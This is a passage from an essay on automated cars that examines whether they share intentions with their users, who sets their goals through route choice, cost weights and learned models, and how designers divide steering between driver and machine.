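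The supervised car is a harder case because it depends on what its driver does. It may monitor whether she is watching the road and alert her if she isn't. But tracking her attention is different from tracking her intention to go to the store. Some industrial presses also don't come down until the operator has both hands on the controls, and nobody concludes that the press and the operator share an intention.

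The car does better on meshing subplans. If the shopper adds a stop at the pharmacy, it works out a new route, and their plans fit again. Only the car adjusts, but Shapiro's chain of command allows for that. More seriously, the car may not tend to discover conflicts she hasn't mentioned. For example, it will take the motorway if she hates it but hasn't said so.

Common knowledge between the car and the shopper is incomplete. Both have the destination, but the shopper may not know that the car is about to change lanes, and the car can drive well without representing what she knows about its plans.

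The two intentions also don't depend on each other in the way Bratman describes. If she cancels the trip, the car drops its goal. If the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain and can't continue, she still wants her groceries and drives the rest of the way herself. Two people carrying a sofa do depend on each other's intentions, because neither can usefully go on alone.

On the whole, Köhler seems right that ordinary automated cars don't share intentions with their users in Bratman's sense. They have some parts of the structure Bratman describes, particularly the readiness to fit their plans to a human's, but they can operate without the rest.

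### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler still has to explain why humans are responsible for what the car does, and he answers that they are using it as an instrument. He allows that the car may really have goals, but says that people can use something with goals as an instrument. His view therefore isn't quite the same as the instrument model on which talk of what the car "wants" is only shorthand.

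His examples are horses used for travel, cattle for ploughing, dogs for finding drugs and cats for controlling pests. These animals act, and humans supervise many of them, but we have a fairly good idea of who should be held responsible when one causes harm. It depends on what the breeder, trainer and user should have done.

Someone who breeds and trains police dogs to sell must train them well enough for the job and make sure that the user will have reasonable control over them. The trainer must also reduce the risks, warn users about those that remain, and check that users know how to handle the dog. The officer who uses the dog must keep it from hurting bystanders, know the risks, and avoid treating it in a way that makes it more dangerous. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is responsible if the dog bites a passer-by.

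The grocery trip works in much the same way. The maker must train and test the driving software, leave the driver enough control, and check that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The shopper must not use the automation in unsuitable conditions or modify the car in ways that raise the risk. Köhler thinks the standards should be stricter than for animals, because designers have more control over a car's behavior than trainers have over a dog's, and users are better placed to assess the risk.

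A shopper who takes a driverless taxi to the store uses it as a passenger once used a horse-drawn cab. If the horse kicked someone, people would naturally question the cabman. Similarly, most of a user's duties fall on the company that operates the taxi.

One worry is that a learning system may do things nobody could foresee. Köhler considers two cases. In the first, people can't predict what the system will do. That is harmless in a chess program, but deploying an armed robot that unpredictable would be reckless, so whoever did it would be responsible. In the second, the system is reliable but its makers can't completely rule out harm. Köhler says the same is true of a well-trained attack dog or any other instrument that carries some risk. If a machine and a dog each had a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, he thinks a person who chose to use either would be equally responsible.

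There may also be cases in which the risk was low and everyone took proper care. Köhler says it is correct that nobody is responsible in these cases, which are accidents rather than responsibility gaps.

A responsibility gap arises only if it seems that somebody *should* be responsible, and Köhler compares the car with other instruments to weaken that impression. Defenders of the gap may feel that he has renamed the problem. Whether the comparison works probably depends on whether people see the car's decision to swerve as more like a brake failing or more like a driver making a choice.

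### Collaborators and products

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration" in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They say collaborators must have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, with comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. Current AI systems are commercial products designed by people and don't have this status.

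They describe the machine's position as "heteronomy", which means being subject to ends that someone else has set. A machine may be very independent in how it reaches an end, but at least one human always chooses that end. Nyholm would agree with this description, but he takes it as evidence that the car is collaborating with the human, while they take it as evidence that it isn't.

The requirement of similar status may be too strong. A parent can't hold a four-year-old morally responsible as she would another adult, but the two can still bake a cake together. Evans and her co-authors could answer that a child's intentions are at least comparable to an adult's. That seems true, but their objection would then rest mostly on the comparison of intentions, which would bring it closer to Köhler's.

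Evans, Robbins and Bryson make a more distinctive political point, which is that the person who chose the machine's ends may have different interests from the person dealing with it. An employee's AI "co-worker" will probably belong to the employer, so the word can hide whose interests it serves. The same applies to the taxi. If the company programs it to choose a pick-up point that suits the fleet, the shopper may have to walk further, and calling the taxi her partner would make that harder to notice. They therefore connect the choice of words with transparency. That concern would remain even if the car did collaborate in some philosophical sense.

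### Less demanding kinds of joint action

Nyholm's defenders can also question whether acting together requires as much as Bratman describes. Many psychologists think that young children act jointly with others before they understand much about other people's minds. If so, there is a simpler kind of joint action that doesn't require each person to have intentions about the other's intentions.

Bratman's partial answer is that the complicated contents of his conditions can be implicit, showing up only in how people are disposed to behave, such as reacting with "oh darn it!" when they realise they have let the other person down. This makes his account easier for children to satisfy. It might also make it easier for machines, because an engineer can build dispositions without settling any questions about inner life.

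In *Planning for Collective Agency*, Butterfill (2016) distinguishes two ways agents can coordinate. In interconnected planning, which is Bratman's kind, my plan is partly about your plan. In parallel planning, each of us plans both my actions and yours. For example, two people who need to get a table through a narrow doorway might both see that it must go through sideways, with one person at each end. If they arrive at the same plan, their movements will fit together even if neither has thought about the other's plan.

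Driving software could do something like this, since it can plan a manoeuvre that includes what it expects other people to do. But if such planning were enough for acting together, the car would be collaborating with every road user it plans for, including the cyclist. A less demanding account of shared intention must still distinguish the friends on Fifth Avenue from the stranger.

Elisabeth Pacherie proposes "shared intention lite", an account based on team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" Each person then intends to do their part in whatever is best for the team. This separates the shopper from the cyclist, because only the shopper is on the car's team. A program could choose actions by how well they serve the car and driver as a pair. But Pacherie also requires each party to see itself as a member of the team,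 and it isn't obvious what in the software would count as seeing itself that way.

Anna Strasser addresses humans and machines more directly, and questions whether both parties to a joint action must meet the same conditions. When an adult and a toddler build a tower of blocks, the adult may supply most of the planning and the understanding that they are building it together. If that is still joint action, perhaps a human and a machine can act jointly with the human supplying most of what is needed. This is probably the most promising approach for Nyholm, because it fits his example of the parent and child in the garden.

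But the less the car has to contribute to count as a collaborator, the less we learn by calling the trip a collaboration. Nyholm uses collaboration to explain why the human is responsible. If the human makes the trip a collaboration by setting the goal, doing the planning and understanding the activity, we could explain her responsibility by pointing directly to those things.

### The car as a team player

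Engineers often talk about human–machine teams without taking a position on whether a machine can share an intention. In an influential 2004 paper on making automation a "team player", Gary Klein and colleagues said that parties to a joint activity should agree to work together, be predictable to each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they both rely on.

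Engineers can turn most of this into tests. They can ask drivers whether the car's lane changes surprise them, and check on a test track whether the car responds to drivers' corrections. A designer can treat even the agreement to work together, which seems to need a mind, as a requirement about behaviour, for instance that the car must signal clearly when it can no longer do its part.

Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, applies the same approach to Bratman. She takes three features from his work: commitment to the joint activity, responsiveness to the other party and commitment to supporting them. She uses them to develop eleven questions for designers, on matters such as how to divide tasks, how to make the machine intelligible, and when it should offer or ask for help. She isn't trying to show that machines have shared intentions, and she doesn't think they should copy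 everything about human collaboration.

Her main example is two flatmates, John and Bob, cleaning their living room. If John vacuums before work and Bob mops in the evening, they have coordinated their plans but don't respond to each other while they clean. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and considers it less than full collaboration. The trip in the second car looks similar, since the shopper and the car drive different stretches and each works alone except at the handovers.

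Köhler could accept every requirement on these lists. A good sheepdog is predictable, takes direction and shows when it is in difficulty, but on his account a farmer can still use it as an instrument. The requirements describe what makes a machine easy to work with, and a machine can meet them whether or not it is a partner.

### Cars that explain themselves

Carmakers have begun to install assistants that can hold a conversation. Suppose the shopper's car tells her that it is moving over because a lorry has broken down ahead, and asks whether she still wants to stop at the pharmacy. This car seems to meet more of Bratman's conditions than a silent one.

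The clearest gain is in common knowledge. She knows what the car is about to do and why, and the car can keep a record of what it has told her and how she replied. Their subplans can also mesh more reliably, because they can discover a disagreement before it matters. The car may even register that she intends to go to the store and revise its plan if she says she has changed her mind, which would give her intention a role it lacked in the taxi.

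How far the car shares an intention with the shopper depends on how it works inside, because the program that talks may be separate from the program that drives. If the assistant receives only a rough summary of the planned manoeuvre, or invents a plausible reason afterwards, she is talking to a program that had no part in the decision. Fluent speech is therefore weak evidence of a shared intention. Better evidence would be that the car's stated reasons produced the manoeuvre and that what she says changes how it drives.

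A car that passed those tests would challenge Köhler's claim that cars don't share intentions with their users, since he leaves open the possibility of building a machine that does. It wouldn't do much to satisfy Gilbert, because on her account the car's saying "let's go" creates a shared intention only if the car can owe the shopper something. It also wouldn't answer Evans, Robbins and Bryson, because a talking car is still a product whose purposes other people have chosen. They might well worry about it more, since a friendly voice makes it easier to mistake a product for a peer.

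### What turns on the dispute

Köhler and Nyholm agree that the driver is responsible in one of Nyholm's two car cases and the company in the other. Köhler thinks that Nyholm's questions about who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows and who understands it are the same questions we would ask if an instrument had caused harm. Similarly, he says that the adult in the bank robbery is responsible because he used the child as an instrument.

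The two explanations could still lead to different verdicts when everyone has been careful. Suppose that the maker tested the car thoroughly and the shopper was watching the road, but the car killed a pedestrian in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. If the senior member of a collaboration answers for whatever it does, Nyholm's approach seems to make some human responsible. He might avoid this by requiring that the human also be at fault, but then the fault would explain much of the human's responsibility. On Köhler's account, the death would be an accident, as it would be if a well-trained horse had bolted.

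## How the car's goals are set and who sets them

Nyholm and Köhler both hold that responsibility for a crash depends partly on whose preferences the car was following. On a trip to the grocery store, the car follows the preferences of several people at once, most of whom the shopper will never meet.

### From the request to the road

The shopper chooses a destination, and navigation software offers a route. She can usually pick a different one, but a developer has decided how the software ranks routes, for example by time, distance or energy use.

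The car's software also needs a driving style, such as how briskly to pull away and how long to wait behind a cyclist. The developer sets the default style and may let the user choose from a few alternatives. The developer also sets the safety margins, such as the smallest acceptable gap to the vehicle ahead. Lawmakers have already set the speed limit and decided what a solid line down the middle of the road means.

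| Goal | Example on the grocery trip | Who mainly sets it | What the shopper can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The store | Passenger | Everything, within the area the car can serve |
| Route | Motorway or back streets | Passenger, from the developer's ranking | Usually the choice of route, though less in a taxi |
| Driving style | When to overtake | Developer | The profile, if the car offers any |
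| Safety margins | Smallest gap to the truck ahead | Developer, under safety regulation | Little or nothing |
| Traffic rules | Speed limit | Lawmaker | Nothing |

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, ask what happens to a person's autonomy when a car takes over some of these decisions. They distinguish a driver's control over manoeuvres and pedals from the freedom to pursue a good life by travelling. They argue that protecting control over manoeuvres favours cars that automate only part of the driving, whereas some gains in freedom to travel require full automation. A shopper whose eyesight is too poor for driving would gain a great deal from a driverless taxi and lose no control over manoeuvres, since she could not drive anyway.

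They also warn that technology can pass personal decisions to designers, engineers, manufacturers or policy-makers who have neither the right nor any particular competence to make them. How far this applies depends on the decision. How sharply the car brakes on an empty road seems to be up to the shopper, but how closely it passes a cyclist is not hers alone to decide, because the cyclist bears most of the risk. If the developer set that margin without asking, the cyclist probably has more reason to complain than the shopper. Santoni de Sio and Fossa allow for this by counting the chance to influence public decisions about transport as a further part of autonomy.

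### How a planner weighs the goals

The planner is the part of the software that turns these goals into movement. In a common design, it generates a set of candidate paths for the next few seconds and discards any that break a hard constraint, for instance by hitting something, leaving the road or demanding more grip than the tyres have. It then gives each remaining path a cost and picks the cheapest. In a simple version:

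total cost = (delay weight × delay) + (risk weight × risk) + (discomfort weight × discomfort)

In an invented example, the shopper's car comes up behind a slow truck. Following the truck would delay the car by 40 seconds, with a risk of 1 and no discomfort. Overtaking would delay it by only 5 seconds, but with a risk of 4 and a discomfort of 3. The weights on delay and discomfort are both 1.

| | Delay | Risk | Discomfort | Total with risk weight 10 | Total with risk weight 12 |
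|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the truck | 40 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 52 |
| Overtake | 5 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 56 |

Raising the risk weight from 10 to 12 makes the car stay behind the truck instead of overtaking it, even though nothing on the road has changed.

A risk weight of 10 means that avoiding one unit of risk is worth 10 seconds of delay. Overtaking saves 35 seconds but adds 3 units of discomfort and 3 units of risk. Each unit of discomfort counts as one second, which leaves a benefit of 32 seconds before counting risk. The car therefore overtakes whenever the risk weight is below 32 ÷ 3, or about 10.7.

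A team of engineers most likely set this number by trying values in simulation and on test drives until they found the car's behavior acceptable. They also decided what counts as one unit of risk, and whether harm to an oncoming driver counts as much as harm to the shopper. The shopper didn't choose the number, and she and the oncoming driver may never learn that it exists.

Because the planner compares totals, raising one weight has much the same effect as lowering the others. Suppose the engineers choose the cautious risk weight of 12, but the shopper selects a brisk profile that raises the delay weight to 1.5. The total is now 72 for following and 58.5 for overtaking, so the planner picks the lower total and the car overtakes. The shopper has undone the engineers' decision about risk by choosing a profile that seems to affect only speed. To prevent this, the developer needs a limit that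 no profile can change.

Hard constraints provide such limits. If the developer has made the rule against crossing a solid line absolute, the planner rules out overtaking before it compares any costs. The developer could instead add a penalty for crossing the line, say 30. With the original weights, overtaking then has a cost of 78 and the car stays behind the truck. But a long enough delay would outweigh the penalty. If the truck were slow enough to cause 120 seconds of delay, following would have a cost of 130 and the car would cross the line.

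Absolute rules can also leave the car stuck. If a delivery van has parked in the lane beside a solid line, every path forward breaks a rule, so the car waits until the van leaves or a human helps.

### Goals inside a learned driving model

A developer can also train a model to drive, either by having it imitate recordings of human drivers or by letting it practise in a simulator that gives it a numerical reward for good driving. Such a model may contain no number labelled "risk weight", but it still trades delay against risk when it overtakes some trucks and follows others.

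When a model is trained by imitation, the balance it strikes between goals such as making progress and avoiding hard braking depends on the people whose driving was recorded and on whoever decided which recordings to keep. When a model is trained with rewards, engineers write down the weights, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting points for hard braking, but the trained model may not strike the balance they intended.

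It can be hard to say who chose a goal that a car has learned, or whether anyone did. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) gives the example of a road where most people ignore the speed limit. A car that learns from those drivers will ignore it too, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

Engineers can recover part of the model's hidden trade-off between delay and risk by testing it. They could put it behind thousands of simulated trucks, vary the delay and the oncoming traffic, and record when it switches from following to overtaking. The results would imply a risk weight for those scenes, though the model might behave differently in others.

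### Changing the goals on the way

The simplest way for a driver to adjust how her car drives is to select a profile, such as "calm" or "sporty". Each profile is a set of weights and margins. The driver chooses the profile, but the developer decides which profiles to offer and how aggressively the car can drive in each one. A profile also stays the same when the driver's mood or the traffic changes. *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car in "assertive" mode that keeps driving aggressively in dense traffic because it has no information about how anxious its driver has become.

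Software can also learn her preferences from her driving. In the invented truck example, suppose she is driving herself and stays behind the truck. If she weighs things as the planner does, her risk weight must be above 10.7. The next day she overtakes a similar truck that would have delayed her by 70 seconds, which puts her risk weight below about 20.7. After enough of these choices, the software has a fairly narrow estimate of her risk weight.

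The method assumes that her driving reveals what she wants, but she may have stayed behind the first truck because she was chatting, and she may want a car to drive more gently than she does. If she habitually speeds, the developer also has to decide whether to let the software learn that habit. Wang and colleagues add that most such systems learn a fixed style from past driving and don't adapt to the driver's state during a trip.

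Spoken instructions are more flexible but need interpreting. "Hurry up" could mean taking a faster route, giving delay more weight or overtaking a particular truck. Large language models have made this interpretation easier. In LanguageMPC, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues review, a language model adjusts the parameters of a mathematical controller, which then works out movements that the car can physically make. Other systems combine spoken requests with a long-term memory of how closely a person likes to follow other vehicles and how fast she likes to accelerate. In all of these systems, the software translates the passenger's words into numerical settings, so it matters whether she can find out what those settings are.

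### Finding a friend at the roadside

Some goals arise at short notice. On the way to the store, the shopper may see a friend on the pavement and want to offer him a lift, but the car will have passed him before she can type a new address into the navigation system. Zhang, You and colleagues (2024) studied how a driver and an automated car might handle this in *Find My Friend*, using a driving simulator made from a car cabin and three large television screens.

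The driver gave the car a photograph of a friend and asked it to look out for him. The car drove down a city street at 40 km/h until the friend appeared among the pedestrians, between 110 and 350 metres away, with a parking space nearby. In the first experiment, the driver spotted the friend before the car did. She then either took over and parked the car herself or told the car to park there. In the second experiment, the car found the friend first. It either asked the driver to approve the detour or told her it had found him and made the detour without asking.

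Each arrangement had three versions of the display. The simplest showed the car scanning pedestrians and announced when it had found a match. The second added reasons, for example by marking the pedestrians the car had ruled out and showing the friend's photograph beside the match. The most detailed also gave predictions and degrees of certainty, such as when the car would arrive and how closely each face resembled the photograph.

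In the first experiment, drivers were more satisfied when they commanded the car than when they took over, and they reported less visual demand and less time pressure. They did not trust the car more or find the system significantly more usable. The paper reports 28 drivers, although its statistical tests fit a sample of 31.

In the second experiment, with 31 drivers, satisfaction was about the same whether or not the car asked for approval. When it asked, drivers had more to look at and felt more stress, but they also felt that they and the car depended on each other more. In interviews, one driver said they would feel "completely controlled" by a car that didn't ask. Another found the question a nuisance because it meant attending to both the road and the car. In both experiments, drivers trusted the car most when it had the fullest display.

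Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the most independent car with the fullest display. The evidence for the display is stronger than the evidence for the independence. The car in the second experiment never picked the wrong person, so drivers had no mistakes to catch at the approval step, though several said that mistakes were what worried them. Each drive also lasted only about 72 seconds, and the drivers pressed a button instead of using the voice and gaze commands that the design calls for.

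The design of the approval step affects who sets the goal, because the car goes to the friend unless the driver refuses. Ignoring the question counts as approval, so a driver who misses it while looking for her sunglasses would agree to a detour without knowing it.

### A go-between for driver and car

MILD (Mediator-in-the-Loop-Driving) puts a software agent between the driver and the automation of a Level 2 car. Wang and colleagues want to turn the driver from a supervisor into a manager who delegates the settings to the agent but keeps authority over the car.

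MILD consists of two AI models. One watches the driver and the road through cameras and, every two seconds, summarises the last ten seconds. The other, a small language model, reads this summary along with the driver's profile and relevant passages from traffic law, the vehicle's specifications and the driver's recorded preferences. It then writes a short plan with an objective, the constraints it consulted and a few actions, each with a reason and evidence. It can suggest a larger following gap, display a warning, or change the heating and lighting. It can't drive the car, because any plan that contains a steering, braking or throttle command is invalid.

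The designers ranked the goals, with the law first, then what the vehicle can do, then the driver's preferences, and last whether the plan fits the situation around the car. In one test scene, an anxious driver was parking in heavy traffic. Her profile listed an assertive driving style, a quiet cabin and a temperature between 22 and 24 °C. MILD set aside the assertive style and advised her to mind the gaps around her. It kept the cabin quiet and set the heating to 23 °C. OpenAI's GPT-5, given the same information, chose 26 °C.

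During training, software scores pairs of plans and nudges the model towards the better one. Half of the score depends on respecting the ranked goals, 30 per cent on citing real evidence and 20 per cent on being complete. The part for the ranked goals is:

goal score = 1 − (severity ÷ 4) − (0.1 × number of violations), with a minimum of 0

Severity is 4 if the plan breaks a law, 3 if it exceeds the vehicle's limits, 2 if it goes against a preference and 1 if it doesn't fit the situation.

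Wang and colleagues call the law a boundary that nothing can override, but in their formula, high scores on other criteria can outweigh breaking it. An illegal plan with perfect evidence and presentation scores 0.5 overall. A legal and complete plan that cites no evidence and ignores one preference scores 0.4, so training would favour the illegal one. The researchers say a separate check could block bad plans once the system is in a car, and a system like this would need one. Oddly, the ranking also means a plan can lose less for too little caution about a hazard than for using a type of alert the driver dislikes. Wang and colleagues justify putting the situation last by saying the cameras' information may be incomplete or wrong.

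The designers also chose the weights. When they raised the share for the ranked goals from 50 to 70 per cent, violations became slightly milder, but human experts who audited the plans rated them slightly lower. Some of the goals also come from another company's model, GPT-5, which drafted the example plans from which MILD learned. People revised 68.5 per cent of these plans, but Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-5's tendencies, such as favouring conservative warnings, may have survived the editing.

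The training seems to have worked by its own measures. In tests on recordings of both driver and road, the scoring stage cut the share of plans with forbidden driving commands from about 8 per cent to 0.35 per cent in one version of MILD. The auditors' average rating rose from 68 to 89 out of 100.

Twenty drivers also rated plans from 1 to 5. In scenes where the driver's state was the main problem, they gave the full system 4.52 for adequacy and a version without information about the driver 2.85. Where the road was the problem, removing information about the road lowered the rating from 4.60 to 2.20. In uneventful scenes it made little difference. These results support monitoring both the driver and the road. They don't show that drivers would follow the advice or drive more safely with it, because the raters were judging plans for recorded scenes. The driver also couldn't respond to the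 system, so the tests provide little evidence about negotiation.

### A passenger in a hurry

Suppose the store closes in ten minutes and the shopper asks her car to break the speed limit. If the developer has made the limit a hard constraint, no profile or spoken request will change it. In the supervised car, she may be able to press the accelerator herself, and she is then responsible for speeding like any other driver. She can't do this in the taxi, so she may arrive after the store closes.

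She might complain that the taxi restricts her freedom. Nyholm and the philosopher Jilles Smids have answered a similar complaint about fitting speed limiters to ordinary cars. They argue that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it.

This answer is convincing when the passenger would only miss a shopping trip, but less so if the passenger is having a heart attack. A human taxi driver might then speed to the hospital. Mecacci and colleagues point out that a driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm may have to justify it to a judge, who can decide that it was reasonable under the doctrine of necessity. They doubt that a similar arrangement would work for a machine.

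### Whether cars should bend the rules as people do

Automated cars that keep strictly to the rules can cause trouble in traffic, because many human drivers don't. A driver stuck behind a car travelling at exactly the speed limit may lose patience and overtake dangerously. Pedestrians who learn that the car always stops may walk out in front of it. Some engineers have therefore proposed programming cars to follow the rules less strictly, as human drivers do.

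Nyholm and Smids discuss this proposal alongside two alternatives. One is to make human driving more like the car's, for instance with speed limiters or alcohol interlocks, which keep a drunk driver from starting the engine. The other is to leave some situations to a human driver. They don't reject human-like driving altogether, but they oppose copying habits that are illegal or immoral. Their main example is speeding, which raises the danger above the level that society has democratically accepted.

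Mecacci and colleagues argue that designers have no democratic mandate to program cars to break a traffic rule routinely, even if drivers commonly break it. Elected lawmakers approved the rules, at least indirectly. Breaking one is still an offence, and designers who program cars to do so routinely have in effect legalised it without asking anyone.

The law leaves some choices to designers. The engineers who chose between risk weights of 10 and 12 helped decide how often cars pull out into the oncoming lane, and no parliament voted on it. A defender of rule-bending could argue that programming cars to speed uses the same kind of power. But lawmakers have already set the speed limit, so the designer would be overriding their decision. The designer's choice would also apply to every car in the fleet, while a person who speeds home one evening decides for one car and may get a fine.

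The objection is weaker when breaking a rule prevents harm. Mecacci and colleagues accept that a car may have good reason to cross a solid line to avoid a collision, but they worry that cars in the foreseeable future won't have the moral sensitivity to recognise when an exception is justified.

The van parked beside a solid line is harder to classify. Nobody is in danger, but most human drivers would check the road and go round. Lawmakers could write the exception themselves, for example by letting automated cars cross the line at low speed when the way is clear. Developers would still have some influence because they would have to define "clear", but lawmakers would decide whether to allow the manoeuvre.

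### Assigned goals and shared goals

A goal is assigned when one party sets it and another pursues it. Sharing a goal requires more, and Bratman's conditions for a shared intention are one demanding account of the requirements. A looser test is whether each party can propose, question and help revise the goal.

Even by the looser test, the destination in an ordinary automated car is an assigned goal. The car in *Find My Friend* comes closer, because it detects the friend and can propose the detour. But the driver had already supplied the photograph and asked for the search, so the detour was a way to carry out her instruction. The drivers' sense of mutual dependence doesn't settle whether the goal was assigned. They rated statements such as "We are dependent on each other in this situation", and a car that waits for someone to press a button depends on her in that sense, as a lift does.

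Lawmakers impose the speed limit on the car, and the car keeps to it even when the shopper would rather it didn't, so the two don't share this aim. This complicates Nyholm's comparison with a child who rakes leaves for a parent, because the car also has instructions from lawmakers, and some of them overrule the shopper's.

A car and its passenger may share a goal to different degrees. If the store has closed early, a car that has only the address will still take the shopper there. A car that also has a record of why she was going could suggest another store that is still open, and she could reject that one because its fish is never fresh and ask for a third. She and the car would then both have contributed to the plan, though only she would go without dinner if it failed.

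## Sharing the steering between driver and machine

The shopper and her supervised car may be heading for the same store but steer differently past a cyclist. She might turn the wheel to leave two metres while the software steers to leave one and a half. The front wheels can hold only one angle at a time, so the car's designers have to decide in advance how to combine the two instructions.

Designers can let the driver and the software steer at the same time (shared control) or have them take turns (traded control). The choice affects how soon drivers notice that the software is steering differently from how they want, and how much effort it takes to override it.

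### Steering by feel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and a motor both exert force on the steering wheel, and the wheel's position remains the direct input to the car (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, *Haptic shared control*, 2011). The driver feels the motor's force, and a sensor can measure the driver's.

Torque is turning force, and its unit is the newton metre (N m). Leaving aside friction and the forces from the tyres:

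total torque = driver's torque + motor's torque

The wheel starts to turn whichever way the total points, and the driver can hold it still by cancelling the motor's torque with her own. In the simplest design, the motor behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the software has chosen:

motor's torque = stiffness × (intended angle − actual angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 N m per degree. The software's intended angle is straight ahead, but the shopper holds the wheel 5° to the left to give the cyclist more room. The motor then pulls to the right with 1 N m. She can tell from the pull that the software would take a straighter line, and she can either resist it or relax her arms and let the wheel come back.

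Actual designs add further terms. A design example in IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016), a tutorial for engineers, uses the car's distance from the centre of the lane, E:

guidance torque = (K₁ × E) + (K₂ × |E| × (actual angle − optimal angle))

The designer tunes the constants K₁ and K₂, including their signs, so that the torque pulls the car back towards the centre of the lane. The first part of the torque grows as the car drifts. The second part is the spring again, but its stiffness also grows as the car drifts, so a driver near the middle of the lane hardly feels it.

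Choosing the stiffness is difficult because the driver struggles to overpower a stiff spring when the software is wrong, but a weak one gives her little help. Abbink and his co-authors found that studies using a fixed strength did not explain their choice, and that most designers seemed to have used trial and error. The results were often good anyway. In a study they review by Griffiths and Gillespie, haptic guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and cut visual demand on drivers by about 29 per cent.

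Abbink and colleagues call the strength of the guidance the "level of haptic authority". This differs from the right to decide, since a driver can legally have the final say and still struggle against a stiff wheel. They point out that the driver will always stay in control if the motor can't exert more force than a human can. But people differ in strength, so a motor that one driver can overpower could be too strong for another.

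### Taking turns

Traded control keeps the driver and the automation from working against each other because only one of them steers at a time. It needs a rule for switching, usually a threshold. In George and colleagues' simulator experiment, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N m of torque. On a wheel with a radius of 20 cm, that is one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

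The shopper in the second car also takes turns driving with the machine, but the turns are longer, since she drives the suburban streets and the car drives the motorway. In a supervised car, control may switch between her and the car several times while she passes one cyclist.

A low threshold makes it easy to correct the car, but also easy to take over by mistake. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly concludes that the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. Under traded control, the car then hands all the steering to a driver who has misjudged the situation. A higher threshold would prevent some of these mistakes but make justified corrections harder.

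### Blending two commands

Designers can also combine the driver's and the machine's commands in software before anything reaches the front wheels:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the steering angle the car carries out, and a is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and the shopper steers 5° left past the cyclist while the machine steers straight ahead, the car steers 2.5° left. Traded control is the special case in which a is always 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes.

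The driver can't necessarily feel this kind of blending. Her steering wheel is at 5° while the front wheels are responding to a command of 2.5°, so she can no longer tell from the steering wheel what the car is doing. Abbink and his co-authors make a similar complaint about aircraft controls that add the pilot's input to the autopilot's. The pilot can't easily tell what the automation is contributing, so can't easily judge when or how to disagree with it. They also expect pilots to lose some of their sense of how the aircraft handles.

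The simplest approach is to keep *a* constant. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses 0.5, a value chosen by rule of thumb. A fixed share is predictable, but it gives an alert driver on a clear road no more influence than a driver distracted by the radio.

An adaptive share changes with the situation. According to *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), it may depend on how far apart the two commands are, or on how confident the software is in its prediction of what the user intends. In confidence-based systems, the user often loses control when the software is most confident. This makes sense if the prediction is right, because the machine can do the work for the user. But if the car is confident that the driver is heading for the motorway, and she has just decided to stop at a pharmacy, she has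 the least influence just when she needs to correct it.

Some systems keep a at 1 and intervene only when the driver's command would lead to an unsafe state. The driver is in charge almost all the time, but may get no help, and no sign that the system would steer differently, until the situation is already serious.

### An obstacle between two safe paths

Averaging works reasonably well when the two commands are close together. It can fail badly when they represent different solutions to the same problem.

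Suppose a box has fallen off a truck and is lying in the middle of the shopper's lane, with room to pass on either side. She steers 10° to the left. The machine steers 10° to the right. Counting left as negative, with a at 0.5:

u = 0.5 × (−10°) + 0.5 × 10° = 0°

The car drives straight into the box, although either party alone would have missed it.

A slightly different share wouldn't help much. If the car needs to steer at least 6° to either side to clear the box, it passes safely on the left when a is 0.8 or more, passes safely on the right when a is 0.2 or less, and hits the box at any value in between. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out more generally that a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. He traces the problem to blending's built-in assumption that each party has only one acceptable plan.

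A collision guard, which makes the car ignore unsafe commands from the driver, can remedy this only if it checks the blended command. The shopper's command and the machine's were each safe, so a guard that checked them separately would let both through. When the guard finds that the blended command would cause a collision, it still has to select one of the two original commands.

Guards can also override a person who has information the machine lacks. Trautman gives the example of a remotely operated robot facing a crowd outside a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The guard detects only the crowd, so it overrides the instruction and steers the robot to the edge of the corridor, where the crowd then traps it.

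Trautman's own solution, generalized shared control, has the software consider several possible paths for both itself and the driver and look for the pair that fits together best. In a simplified version, suppose the software rates the right-hand path at 0.55 and the left-hand path at 0.45, so it would go right without the driver's input. The driver's movement of the wheel fits the left-hand path much better, say 0.9 against 0.1. Multiplying the ratings gives about 0.41 for left and 0.06 for right, so the car goes left. The driver's command changes which of two workable paths the car takes, rather than being averaged with the software's preferred path.

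The car ignores the startled driver's jerk on the wheel because none of the software's plausible paths crosses into oncoming traffic. That is right if the software represents the scene correctly, but if it has missed a fallen tree and the other lane is the only way past, ignoring the driver could kill her. Trautman claims that his method is optimal, but this depends on the model of how driver, machine and surroundings affect each other, and he acknowledges that engineers don't know the full model in advance. He also uses driving cases to illustrate the method and does not report road tests of them.

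### Steering as a game

Some designers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out how much the driver and the automation should each contribute. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, describe two versions from earlier research on lane changes. In a Stackelberg game, the driver leads and the automation chooses its best response. In a Nash game, the designer looks for a pair of contributions where neither party could do better by changing only its own.

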